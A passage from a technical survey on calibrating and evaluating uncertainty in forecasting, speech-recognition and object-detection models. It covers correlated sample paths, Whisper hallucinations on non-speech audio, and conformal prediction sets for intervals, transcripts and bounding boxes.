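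One cause, according to Adler and colleagues, is that models treat the steps within one pass as independent. Values sampled this way aren't related to each other as they would be in a real series, so they distort the next pass's forecast.

### From single steps to whole paths

A forecaster can give the correct distribution at every step and still be badly wrong about the period as a whole. Suppose two forecasters predict a power company's daily demand for a week. Both give the correct distribution for each day, a Gaussian with a mean of 100 gigawatt-hours and a standard deviation of 10. The true correlation in demand is 0.8 between neighbouring days and 0.64 between days two apart, and it keeps falling in the same way as the gap grows. One forecaster treats the days as independent, and the other assumes they all rise and fall together.

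| Assumption about the days | 80% interval for the weekly total | How often it contains the total | Stated chance of a total above 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 666 to 734 | 45% | 3% |
| Correct dependence | 628 to 772 | 80% | 19% |
| All move together | 610 to 790 | 89% | 24% |

All three forecasts have the same PCE, QCE and CRPS, because those measures are computed separately for each day. The expected total is also 700 in each case. Only the spread of the total differs, and a company that bought fuel based on the first forecast would run short far more often than it planned.

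Ignoring dependence between days can overstate risk as well as understate it. In a seven-day forecast, each day's value has a 10% chance of exceeding its 0.9-quantile. The chance that at least one of the seven does so is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, if the days are independent, but 10% if they all move together.

Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that, in general, separate distributions for each step can't determine the probability of an event that depends on several steps. They also warn against adding up quantiles. The seven daily 0.9-quantiles add up to 790, which is the 0.9-quantile of the weekly total only if all the days move together. In their survey, two-thirds of recent foundation models produced only a single value or one parametric distribution per step. The original Chronos model samples paths, but the faster and more accurate Chronos-Bolt and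 Chronos-2 predict quantiles for each step.

### Adding dependence back

A user can restore some of the missing dependence between steps without retraining the model. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Gaussian copula, which draws values that are correlated across steps but keeps each step's distribution. The method draws one standard normal number per step, with a correlation of ρ between neighbouring steps, ρ² between steps two apart, and so on. It then converts each number to a probability and takes the model's quantile at that probability. If the numbers for two neighbouring days are 1.3 and 1.0, the path takes roughly the 0.90-quantile on the first day and the 0.84-quantile on the second. The method estimates ρ from the correlation between neighbouring values in the series'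 history.

The usual alternative is to run the model one step at a time and feed each sampled value back in. On a set of daily series, the copula was between 3.7 and 100 times as fast, depending on the model, and its paths were about as realistic or better. Baron and colleagues measured realism with the variogram score:

VS = Σ over pairs of steps (√|x_i − x_j| − average of √|y_i − y_j| over the sampled paths)²

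Here x is the actual series and y is a sampled path. Lower scores are better. In the demand example, the actual difference between neighbouring days has a standard deviation of 6.3, but it is 14.1 in paths that treat the days as independent, so those paths are too jagged and score badly. The score depends only on differences, so adding 50 to every value of every path would not change it. A tester therefore also needs CRPS or another step-wise score.

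Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, isolated the effect of dependence by keeping the same sampled values at every step and changing only which values belonged to the same path. Across three foundation models and 14 tasks, adding dependence over time improved the variogram score by about 20% compared with independent sampling. The energy score, which Perez-Diaz and colleagues give as an example of a metric for whole paths, improved by less than 3%, so a tester who reported only that score could easily miss that the paths had no dependence at all. A fixed high value of ρ worked nearly as well as an estimated one.

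### Testing the calibration of paths

A better variogram score doesn't prove that the paths are calibrated, but *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) describes how to test this directly. The tester chooses a summary that turns a path into one number, such as the weekly total, and computes it for the actual series and for each sampled path. With nine sampled paths, the actual total can rank anywhere from first to tenth. If the paths are calibrated, each rank turns up equally often over many forecasts, so the histogram of ranks is flat. It can be read in the same way as a PIT histogram. For the forecaster who assumed independent days, it would be U-shaped, because the actual total would too often be higher or lower than all nine sampled totals.

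Allen and colleagues recommend several simple summaries, each aimed at a different fault. The mean of the path gives the same ranks as the total, and the variance within the path tests how much the values spread out. For dependence, they use

−(half the mean squared difference between neighbouring values) / (variance within the path)

A smooth path has a higher value than a jagged one. If the actual series usually ranks near the top among the sampled paths, those paths have too little dependence between steps.

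In simulations with known faults, the dependence summary separated forecasts with too much correlation from those with too little, and it was unaffected by errors in the mean. The energy score also detected faults, but it was much less informative as a summary because the histogram had almost the same shape whatever the fault was.

They then tested five-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 1,056 points on a grid over central Europe. Each "path" here is a map, so the dependence being tested is between neighbouring places rather than neighbouring hours. The raw forecasts were slightly overconfident at single points, and a standard statistical correction fixed that. But the correction treats each point separately, so it needs a second step to restore the dependence between points. One method copies the pattern of the raw forecasts, and another, the Schaake shuffle, copies patterns from past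 weather. Both produced forecasts with too little dependence between neighbouring points, although the shuffle came closer. The test rejected the hypothesis that the dependence was calibrated, both for the raw forecasts and for the two corrected versions.

Allen and colleagues reached that verdict using e-values, which let a tester check the evidence after every forecast without fixing the sample size in advance. With 11 sampled maps there are 12 possible ranks. If earlier forecasts suggest that the top rank occurs 25% of the time instead of one time in 12, seeing it again multiplies the evidence against calibration by 12 × 0.25 = 3. A rank that has been rare reduces the evidence. For forecasts one step ahead, the tester rejects calibration at the 5% level once the product of these factors reaches 20. Five-day-ahead forecasts made on consecutive days overlap, so their errors are related.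 The tester therefore averages five separate products and rejects calibration when the average reaches about 87, or a higher threshold when testing several summaries at once.

These results are for wind maps, and Allen and colleagues leave time series to future work. The 14-model study also lists calibration across time as an open task, so its results don't show whether any of the models could be trusted to forecast a weekly total. A company that only needs the total can add up each sampled path and check the coverage and CRPS of the sums, which doesn't require a general theory of paths. This test will take a long time, though, because a year contains only 52 separate weeks, and a perfectly calibrated 80% interval could easily contain the total in anywhere from 36 to 47 of them.

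## Missed and invented outputs

A skipped word or a missed pedestrian has no confidence score to check, so most evaluations leave out these errors. Kuhn and colleagues excluded 7,489 deleted words from their 2025 test of speech services, and most measures of calibration error for detectors cover only the boxes the detector returned. An invented output, such as a sentence nobody spoke, does have a confidence score, which can be high.

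### Counting the missing words

A network that estimates word confidence can also estimate how many words are missing. Qiu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Task Learning for End-to-End ASR Word and Utterance Confidence…*, extended an earlier word-confidence module in this way. For each word in the transcript, the new module gives the probabilities that it is right, substituted or inserted. For each gap, including those before the first word and after the last, it predicts an average number of missing words, m. If the alignment shows that e words are missing there, the training cost is

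m − e ln m

The expected cost is lowest when m equals the true average. Adding up the predictions gives the expected numbers of deletions D, substitutions S and insertions I in a transcript of L words, and

estimated WER = (D + S + I) / (L + D − I)

The denominator estimates how many words the speaker said. Suppose the speaker says "turn the pump off now", the recogniser outputs "turn the pump off", and the module predicts 0.6 deletions, 0.3 substitutions and 0.1 insertions. The denominator is then 4 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 4.5, and the estimated WER is 1.0/4.5, or 22%, close to the true 20%. The mean word confidence is 0.90, which would suggest an error rate of only 10%.

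The table shows results on about 14,000 spoken Google searches. The last column is the typical (root mean squared) difference between estimated and actual accuracy, where accuracy is 1 − WER.

| Module trained to predict | Word NCE | AUROC for error-free utterances | Error in estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.348 | 0.765 | 0.226 |
| Words and deletions | 0.350 | 0.767 | 0.216 |
| Words and whole utterances | 0.378 | 0.810 | 0.223 |
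| All three | 0.365 | 0.810 | 0.213 |

Predicting deletions improved the accuracy estimate slightly and changed little else. Predicting whether the whole utterance was correct helped the other two measures more. That label also reflects deletions, since one missing word makes the utterance wrong. Qiu and colleagues did not score the deletion counts separately, so the evidence that the module can locate a gap is mostly anecdotal. In one synthetic address, the module lowered the confidence from 0.62 to 0.24 for a wrong word that followed a missing one.

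### Scoring and suspecting missed objects

The three global measures proposed by Conde and colleagues give a missed object a confidence of zero because, they reason, a detector implicitly gives zero to every place where it reports nothing. They tested the measures by adding increasing numbers of missed objects to the output of a YOLOv5 detector on COCO. All three measures rose steadily, while D-ECE did not change. D-ECE even got slightly worse when they added correct boxes with confidences between 0.8 and 1. Such boxes have a mean confidence of about 0.9 and a precision of 1, so D-ECE counts them as underconfident.

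Giving a missed object a confidence of zero can be harsh. If the software discards a box around a real pedestrian because its confidence is only 0.25, the squared error rises from 0.56 to 1, although the detector had partly recognised the person. The method also needs labelled images, so it can't be used to flag missed objects while the detector is in use.

In *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023) use the boxes a detector discards to flag video frames that may contain missed objects. Their suspiciousness score for a frame is the total area of all boxes below the confidence cut-off. A large total suggests that the detector was unsure about much of the scene.

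Ghobrial and colleagues tested the score with YOLOv5 on people in COCO and in a smaller collection of 902 images. The baseline flagged every frame that had any box below the cut-off. The score improved the precision of the flags by about 10% at low cut-offs and not at all at high ones, averaging about 5%. Some of this gain may come from tuning, because they chose the area threshold that gave the best F1 score at each cut-off, and the baseline had no such threshold.

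Using area also makes distant people count for very little. A doubtful box of 100 by 200 pixels adds as much to the score as 88 boxes of 12 by 19 pixels, the median size of a person in Zhang and Su's drone images. If the detector produced no candidate box for a pedestrian, the score doesn't reflect the omission.

### Refusing a whole image

Oksuz and colleagues let a detector refuse an image. The detector refuses if the average uncertainty of its three most confident boxes is above a threshold, where a box's uncertainty is one minus its confidence. To set the threshold without unfamiliar images, they black out all the labelled objects in ordinary validation images and use the results as examples of images to refuse.

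Their test used 45,000 images with objects the detector knew, corrupted copies of these images, and 110,000 images without any known objects. A detector had to accept lightly and moderately corrupted images, could refuse severely corrupted ones without penalty, and had to refuse images without known objects. They ran the test once for everyday scenes and once for driving.

The three-box average separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. Averaging over all boxes gave 0.84 to 0.92, probably because each image can have up to 100 boxes and most of them are noise. The task was easiest with close-ups of house numbers, where the AUROC was 0.99 or more. Detectors trained on COCO had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 for everyday photographs containing only unfamiliar objects.

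The overall score is the harmonic mean of three parts: how well the detector refuses images, its quality on normal images, and its quality on corrupted ones. The best detectors scored only 43.5% on everyday scenes and 44.7% on driving. The best everyday detector scored 88.9% on refusal but only 41.7% on normal images and 29.6% on corrupted ones. Its localisation-aware calibration error was 16.4%, but its LRP error, which includes missed objects, was 72.3%.

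A system that refuses uncertain images can't catch a single missed object in an otherwise ordinary scene. If a detector reports three cars with confidences of 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90 and misses a pedestrian, the image's uncertainty is 0.08 and the system accepts it. The system would probably refuse an image of an empty road, because it has no confident boxes. This counts as correct in the test, which defines an image without known objects as one to refuse.

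It is harder to tell from a detector's confidence alone whether an image is damaged. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), the confidence of the top three boxes separated clean from corrupted COCO images with an AUROC of 0.53 at the lowest severity and 0.78 at the highest. Heavy blur can cause a detector to output no boxes, the same result as for an empty scene.

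Becker and colleagues instead trained a small added network to group images by type of damage, regardless of their content. An image's score is its distance from the average clean image. This gave an AUROC of 0.89 at the lowest severity and 0.97 at the highest, but only 0.69 for real heavy snow in one driving dataset. However, the detector may still get a damaged image right. The test by Oksuz and colleagues penalises refusing lightly corrupted images, so a monitor that flags all of them would do badly on it.

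### Text from recordings without speech

Speech recognisers also have to handle recordings that contain no speech, such as a pause in a phone call. The correct transcript is then empty, so WER would divide the number of inserted words by zero. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, use a hallucination rate for this case:

hallucination rate = clips that produced any text / all clips without speech

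This treats one stray word the same as an invented paragraph. In a test on 8,732 clips of city noise, Whisper large-v3 output just the word "so" for 55.2% of the clips. Only 8.5% of the invented texts had more than five tokens.

Inventions also occur in transcriptions of real speech. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, Koenecke and colleagues found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions. About 38% of the inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they described violence or implied false authority. Inventions were more common for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses.

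In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of noise, silence and natural sounds. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of the invented outputs, and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Others credited subtitle writers, which suggests that the model learned them from video subtitles in its training data.

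The length of a clip mattered more than the kind of sound. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 clips to fixed lengths, Whisper produced text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. Length also mattered when they added noise before or after the speech in 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed perfectly. They detected invented text in 0.3% of the files with one second of noise and 44.5% with thirty seconds.

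Recognisers other than Whisper also produce text from noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer recognisers on 1,000 difficult noise clips. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of them, and Fun-ASR for 29.3%. Their own model, designed for whispered speech, did so for 4.5%. It includes a module that estimates how unclear the audio is and passes the estimate to the language model that writes the transcript. The training data also included hours of pure noise, which may account for some of the difference.

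### What suppressing inventions costs

The simplest remedies leave the recogniser unchanged. A voice activity detector removes stretches without speech before transcription, and a phrase filter deletes known inventions afterwards. On another set of recordings padded with noise, Barański and colleagues measured a WER of 104.8% without a remedy, 17.1% with a phrase filter that also removed repeated text, 8.0% with the voice activity detector Silero, and 6.5% with both. They also report that the filter cut detected inventions to zero, but that figure means little because they used the same phrase list and repetition check to detect inventions.

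A phrase filter can't safely delete things people really say, so Barański and colleagues left "thank you" off their list, although it was the most common invented phrase.

Other remedies change the recogniser itself. The table compares five on the city noise clips and on clean LibriSpeech recordings, all with Whisper large-v3.

| Remedy | Hallucination rate, before | After | WER on speech, before | After |
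|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off three attention heads | 99.97% | 24.10% | 2.12% | 3.57% |
| Retrain the three heads | 99.97% | 15.51% | 2.12% | 2.19% |
| Steer the encoder | 95.98% | 19.88% | 2.11% | 3.70% |
| Edit the decoder for likely noise | 76.08% | 2.74% | 4.06% | 6.17% |
| Edit the decoder always | 76.08% | 0.87% | 4.06% | 12.95% |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, who switched off Whisper's attention heads (components that select which earlier information to use) one at a time and found that three caused most of the hallucinations. They then retrained only those heads on noise paired with empty transcripts. Retraining the whole decoder this way cut the hallucination rate to 0.01% but raised WER to 100%, the score of a recogniser that outputs nothing.

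Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, translated the encoder's internal values into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They then shifted the ten features that best predicted hallucinations. On their full set of non-speech clips, the hallucination rate fell from 86.88% to 27.33%. WER on the harder LibriSpeech recordings rose from 4.02% to 7.58%, though the paper describes the loss of accuracy on English speech as small. The loss was much larger on Chinese speech. The share of wrong characters on the AISHELL-1 collection rose from 10.5% to 66.2%, partly because the network that extracts the features had not been trained on Chinese.

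The last two rows come from Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*. They compared the internal state of Whisper's decoder on noise clips that produced text and noise clips that didn't, found the directions in which the two groups differed most, and removed those directions during transcription. The gentler version removes them only when Whisper gives at least a 5% probability that the clip has no speech.

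The starting rates in the table differ, even though the recogniser and the clips are the same, because Wang and colleagues count any text as a hallucination, while the other two teams first apply different versions of Whisper's built-in filter. Hallucination rates from different papers are comparable only if the filters match.

Suppressing invented transcripts can also cause real speech to be missed. Unmodified Whisper discarded 0.04% of the clean speech recordings as noise, while the gentler decoder edit discarded 2.86% and the constant one 10.50%. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips contain no speech. At these rates, the gentler edit would prevent about 73 invented transcripts and lose about 25 real ones, while the constant edit would prevent about 75 and lose about 94. Tests of such edits should report both how many invented transcripts they prevent and how many real ones they lose.

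By that standard, a voice activity detector looks better than editing the decoder. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the gentler edit with WhisperX, which removes non-speech before running Whisper. WhisperX had a higher average hallucination rate over three noise collections, 5.24% against 4.09% for the gentler edit. But it discarded no speech recordings, and its WER on clean speech was 2.67%, against 6.17% for the gentler edit. Voice activity detectors also fail on some sounds, and Wang and colleagues cite a test in which one of them, Silero, was right about only 61% of clips in another noise collection.

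### Whether confidence flags inventions

By default, Whisper's built-in filter discards a text only if the probability that the clip contains no speech is above 0.6 and the mean log-probability of the tokens is below −1. Aparin and colleagues found that invented text often has high token probabilities and a low no-speech probability, so it passes the filter. One likely reason is that each token's probability depends on the text so far. Once a transcript begins "thanks for", the word "watching" is very likely whatever the audio contains.

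The no-speech probability is more useful for filtering out hallucinations in some versions of Whisper than in others. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded every text whose no-speech probability was above a threshold. For the medium version, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 cut the average hallucination rate from 29.5% to 13.1%, while the share of speech recordings discarded rose only from 0.14% to 0.80%. For large-v3, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 cut the rate only from 47% to 46%.

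Whisper's internal values contain more information than these two scores. Aparin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal values to predict which noise clips would pass the filter, and it reached an AUROC of about 0.8 for large-v3. None of the clips contained speech, so the result doesn't show that the classifier could tell an invented sentence from a real one.

### Confident boxes on unknown objects

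The closest equivalent in object detection is a confident but wrong label on a real object of a kind the detector wasn't trained to detect. For example, a detector trained to detect cows but not deer may draw a box around a deer and label it "cow" with a confidence of 0.9.

One remedy is to check each detection after the detector makes it. In *SAFE*, Wilson et al. (2023) trained a small network on a detector's internal features to tell normal objects from slightly manipulated ones, then used it to flag unknown objects. With the threshold set to keep 95% of detections of known objects, the network failed to flag 17.7% of unknown objects on the OpenImages collection, compared with 48.3% for the best earlier method.

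Ghobrial and colleagues check whether a detected object has the parts it should have. They trust a "person" box more if separate detectors find a face, a hand or legs inside it. This improved precision by about 20% on average over all confidence cut-offs, but it did not help at high cut-offs, where the confident mistakes are. A mannequin would probably also pass the check, because it has the same parts as a person.

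Another approach trains the detector to report such objects as "unknown". *UADet* (2024) finds that earlier detectors of this type missed many unknown objects because they made poor use of unlabelled objects in the training images. Its method found 1.8 times as many unknown objects as the previous best method and was slightly better at detecting known classes.

Oksuz and colleagues object to testing detectors on unknown objects box by box. Unless someone has labelled every pixel of the training images, nobody can tell whether an unlabelled object is unknown or part of the background the detector learned to ignore. They therefore judge whole images, but this doesn't help when an image contains both familiar and unfamiliar objects, such as a deer among cars.

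Forecasting has no exact equivalent of a missed or invented output, because a forecaster gives one distribution for every time step the user requests.

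## Prediction sets and intervals with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction turns a model's output on new data into a set of labels or a range of values that is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Recalibration can bring a model's stated probabilities closer to what happens, but it doesn't guarantee any particular coverage on new data. Conformal prediction works with any model, even an inaccurate one, and doesn't assume that errors follow a particular distribution. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, and interest from machine learning researchers has grown rapidly over roughly the last ten years.

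### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labelled cases that the model did not train on. Suppose an electricity forecaster has a calibration set of 99 days, and a grid operator wants intervals that contain the day's peak demand 90% of the time.

1. Give each of the 99 days an error score, here the absolute difference between forecast and demand.
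2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 42 megawatts.
4. For a new day, include every value whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the forecast is 1,000 megawatts, the interval runs from 958 to 1,042.

*Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives the same procedure for any kind of output. For n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the score with rank

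⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90. For a classifier, a common score is one minus the probability of a label, so the set contains every label whose probability is high enough. If the rank is larger than n, no calibration score is high enough and the set has to include everything. A 90% target therefore needs at least 9 calibration cases, and a 99% target needs at least 99.

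### Why exchangeability is enough

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. Zerva and Martins (2023) note in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation* that independent cases from one distribution are always exchangeable, so the assumption is weaker than independence.

The 90% guarantee follows from ranking the new day's score together with the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 days are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, so the interval contains the true demand with probability 90/100, or 90%.

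Ties can only raise the coverage. Without them, it exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), as Zerva and Martins explain, so the method doesn't reach its target by making the intervals needlessly wide.

The proof doesn't assume that the forecasts are accurate. A forecaster who predicts 1,000 megawatts every day also gets 90% coverage, but with a much larger threshold.

### An average over days and calibration sets

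The 90% is an average over all days. If the intervals contain demand on 95% of workdays and 77.5% of weekend days, the average is still 90%, but demand falls outside the interval on 22.5% of weekend days, more than twice the planned 10%. Calibrating weekends separately fixes this, though it leaves fewer days for setting each threshold. However, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input without assumptions about the distribution, according to proofs cited in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024).

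The 90% is also an average over calibration sets, as *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out. An operator has only one calibration set, which may by chance give a threshold that is too low. With 99 independent days and no ties, the true coverage of a threshold has a standard deviation of three percentage points, and about 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. With 1,000 days, the standard deviation falls to about one point. Zerva and Martins suggest a calibration set of roughly this size for most purposes.

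### Sets of transcripts

Step 4 cannot be carried out directly for a transcript, because there are too many possible word sequences to list and check each one's score. *Conformal Autoregressive Generation* (Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez, 2023) proposes two methods that avoid this problem, both based on beam search, which keeps only the most promising candidates.

The simpler method runs an ordinary beam search and keeps the candidates whose probability is above a threshold. It sets the threshold using only the calibration cases where the beam contains the correct answer. The coverage is then a product:

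P(correct answer in the set) = P(in the beam) × P(kept, if in the beam)

Conformal prediction guarantees only how often the threshold keeps the true transcript when the beam contains it. If the beam contains the true transcript for 84% of recordings and the threshold keeps it in 95% of those cases, coverage is about 80%. A lower threshold can raise this to 84% at most, because it can't bring back a transcript that the search has discarded. A tester can measure how often the beam contains the true transcript, but can't choose that rate. *SAFER*, a question-answering method, handles a similar limit by declining to answer when it can't reach the required coverage within a maximum number of sampled answers.

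The other method changes the beam search itself. At every step, it keeps all partial sequences above a threshold for that step, so the number of candidates grows when the model is unsure. The operator can choose the coverage in advance, but the steps compound. If each step keeps the correct sequence with probability 0.99, then after 20 steps the guarantee is

0.99²⁰ = 0.82

A 90% guarantee for 20 tokens requires about 99.5% coverage at each step. For 200 tokens it requires about 99.95%, and setting a threshold that strict takes roughly 1,900 calibration recordings.

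Deutschmann and colleagues tested both methods on adding two whole numbers and on predicting the products of chemical reactions, which a model can write as a string of characters. Like transcription, each task has one correct sequence for each input, though neither involves speech. The table gives the results of the step-by-step method.

| Task | Guarantee per step | Guarantee for the whole answer | Measured coverage | Mean number of candidates |
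|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 5 steps | 99% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
| Addition, 5 steps | 98% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 4.8 |
| Addition, 5 steps | 95% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Reactions, 50 steps | 99.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |
| Reactions, 50 steps | 99% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |

Measured coverage is above the guarantee partly because many answers end before the last step. For reactions, raising the coverage from 69% to 81% multiplied the number of candidates by eleven, and many of the final sets had more than 100. At 69% coverage, the adaptive beam averaged 4.1 candidates and did better than an ordinary beam of five, which contained the correct product 64% of the time.

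Coverage also varied with answer length in the addition task, so the overall figure doesn't apply to short and long answers separately. In *COVER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to the compounding and to the use of one threshold per step, which tends to discard rare tokens. Their method groups tokens with similar score distributions and gives each group its own threshold. Its guarantee for the whole sequence reaches the target coverage only as the calibration set grows, while Deutschmann and colleagues' guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size.

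### Tests on speech itself

Few studies have tested conformal prediction on speech recognition. Ernez, Arnold and colleagues (2023) knew of no earlier ones when they wrote *Applying the conformal prediction paradigm for the uncertainty quantification*. They used wav2vec 2.0, an open-source recogniser, on 2,620 clean audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech. Their widest beam search produced about 312 candidate transcripts per recording. The top candidate was exactly right for 61.6% of recordings. The correct transcript was among the candidates for only 84%, so no threshold could produce sets that contain it 90% of the time.

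Ernez and colleagues aimed for an 80% success rate and relaxed the rule for success, requiring only that a set contain one transcript with a word error rate below 2%. The sets succeeded for about 82% of recordings and contained about 30 transcripts on average. The relaxed rule hardly differs from requiring a perfect transcript, because the recordings average 20 words and one wrong word in 20 is an error rate of 5%. Only recordings of more than 50 words can have a mistake and still meet the rule. Going from 62% to 82% therefore gave someone about 29 extra transcripts to read. According to the paper's summary, the word error rate is guaranteed to be below 2% with 80% confidence, but this applies only to the best transcript in each set, and the user isn't told which one that is.

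A faster search with about 102 candidates took roughly a tenth of the time, and its sets contained 36 to 44 transcripts.

A list of 30 sentences is hard to use, so Ernez and colleagues also made a prediction set for each word of the top transcript. A small classifier used features such as how often the word appeared in the other candidates. Each set contained "right", "wrong" or both, which means uncertain. The table gives the results at a 90% target, without an extra correction for unlucky calibration sets.

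| Calibration | Coverage, all words | Coverage, right words | Coverage, wrong words | Words marked uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words together | 90% | 93% | 49% | 6% |
| Right and wrong words separately | 90% | 90% | 90% | 55% |

With a single threshold, the method met its 90% coverage target while labelling half the wrong words as definitely right. Only about one word in 18 was wrong, so these failures barely affected average coverage. Calibrating right and wrong words separately fixed the coverage, but more than half of all words were then labelled uncertain. The 90% detection rate for badly transcribed words reported in the paper's abstract applies only to this much less useful version.

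Conformal methods may be more practical when a program reads the candidate transcripts. Some transcription systems pass a fixed number of candidates to a large language model, which writes a corrected transcript. In *Confident and Adaptive Generative Speech Recognition via Risk Control*, Damri and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026) instead choose the number for each recording based on the recogniser's confidence. They limit how much the expected word error rate can rise above the best achievable with the same model and candidates. The corrections were at least as good as those from a fixed number and used fewer candidates on average. Because the guarantee is relative, the corrected transcript can still be bad if all the candidates are bad.

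Other papers apply conformal prediction to tasks related to speech recognition. *Conformal prediction for text infilling and part-of-speech prediction* (2021) gives sets of possible words for the gaps that a speech recogniser left in the transcript of a TED talk, but only as an illustration with three sentences. *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets* (2025) predicts emotions from a fixed list, so ordinary conformal classification is enough. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (Rozenfeld and Laufer Goldshtein, 2026) cites four recent uses of conformal prediction in speech processing, all for finding where a sound comes from.

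### Boxes with guaranteed margins

The simplest method for bounding boxes measures how far each predicted edge is from the true edge on the calibration objects, and uses the resulting threshold as a margin. Timans and colleagues put the margin on both sides of each edge, which gives an outer box and an inner box. A car can use the outer box to avoid an object, and a robot arm can use the inner box to decide where to grip one.

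A box is wrong if any of its four edges is wrong, so a 90% guarantee for each edge gives only a 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60% guarantee for the whole box. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error by four, so each edge needs 97.5% coverage. If edge errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, the margin grows from 6.6 to 9.0 pixels. A pedestrian's box of 40 by 80 pixels then has an outer box of 58 by 98, with 78% more area. For a person of 12 by 19 pixels, the median size in Zhang and Su's drone images, the outer box would have almost five times the area of the original, and the inner box would vanish.

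Edge errors are often related, but the Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this. Scoring each object by its worst edge and calibrating that single score gives narrower margins. Timans and colleagues use this method but first convert the errors to ranks, so that an edge with larger typical errors doesn't dominate the score.

The margin can also vary between objects. One version trains several detectors and divides each error by the standard deviation of their predictions. If the threshold for this ratio is 2.1, an edge gets a margin of 4.2 pixels when the standard deviation is 2 pixels, and 12.6 pixels when it is 6. Another version trains the detector to predict quantiles for each edge and then shifts these quantiles by a calibrated amount.

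### Wrong classes

Timans and colleagues calibrate the margins separately for each class, since errors for buses do not reliably predict errors for bicycles. But the detector may misclassify a truck as a car and apply the wrong margin. Their two-step method therefore starts with a set of labels that contains the true class with 99% probability.

Suppose a detector gives an object a probability of 0.55 for "car", 0.40 for "truck" and 0.05 for "bus", and the calibrated cut-offs are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.12. The label set is then "car or truck", because only those two probabilities exceed their cut-offs. If the margin is 6 pixels for cars and 10 for trucks, a margin of 10 pixels is safe for both. A detector that often confuses classes will therefore have wider margins but keep its coverage.

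Timans and colleagues multiply the 99% guarantee for the label by the 90% target for the box to get 0.99 × 0.90 = 89.1%, which assumes that the two errors are independent. They may not be, since a half-hidden truck may well have both a wrong label and a badly placed box. Dropping the assumption lowers the guarantee only to 89%, because the chance of at least one error is at most 1% + 10% = 11%.

In tests on several real-world datasets, the intervals reached the desired coverage and were what the paper calls "practically tight". The theory predicts this coverage when calibration and test images come from the same source, so the width of the intervals is the more informative finding. The method also counts every object as a separate calibration case, which is a doubtful assumption because objects in one image share its lighting and blur and may not be fully exchangeable with objects in a new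 image.

### Missed objects

The two-step guarantee covers only objects that the detector finds, because a missed pedestrian, for example, has no box to enlarge. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for missed objects by calibrating three settings: the confidence cut-off for keeping a box, the margin around the box and the size of the label set.

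They build on conformal risk control, which replaces the yes-or-no question of coverage with any loss between 0 and a maximum B that never increases as the setting becomes more cautious. An example is the share of objects missed in an image. The rule picks the least cautious setting for which

(sum of the losses on the n calibration images + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B is the largest possible loss, which the rule uses for the new image because its actual loss is unknown. With 99 images, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the losses may total at most 9. If they total 14 at a cut-off of 0.5, 8.5 at 0.3 and 6 at 0.2, the rule selects 0.3, the highest of these three cut-offs that meets the limit. The expected share of missed objects in a new image is then at most 10%. If the loss is 1 for an uncovered case and 0 for a covered one, the rule becomes ordinary conformal prediction, as *Conformal Prediction* (2024)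 shows. At most 9 of the 99 cases may then be uncovered, which again puts the threshold at the 90th smallest score.

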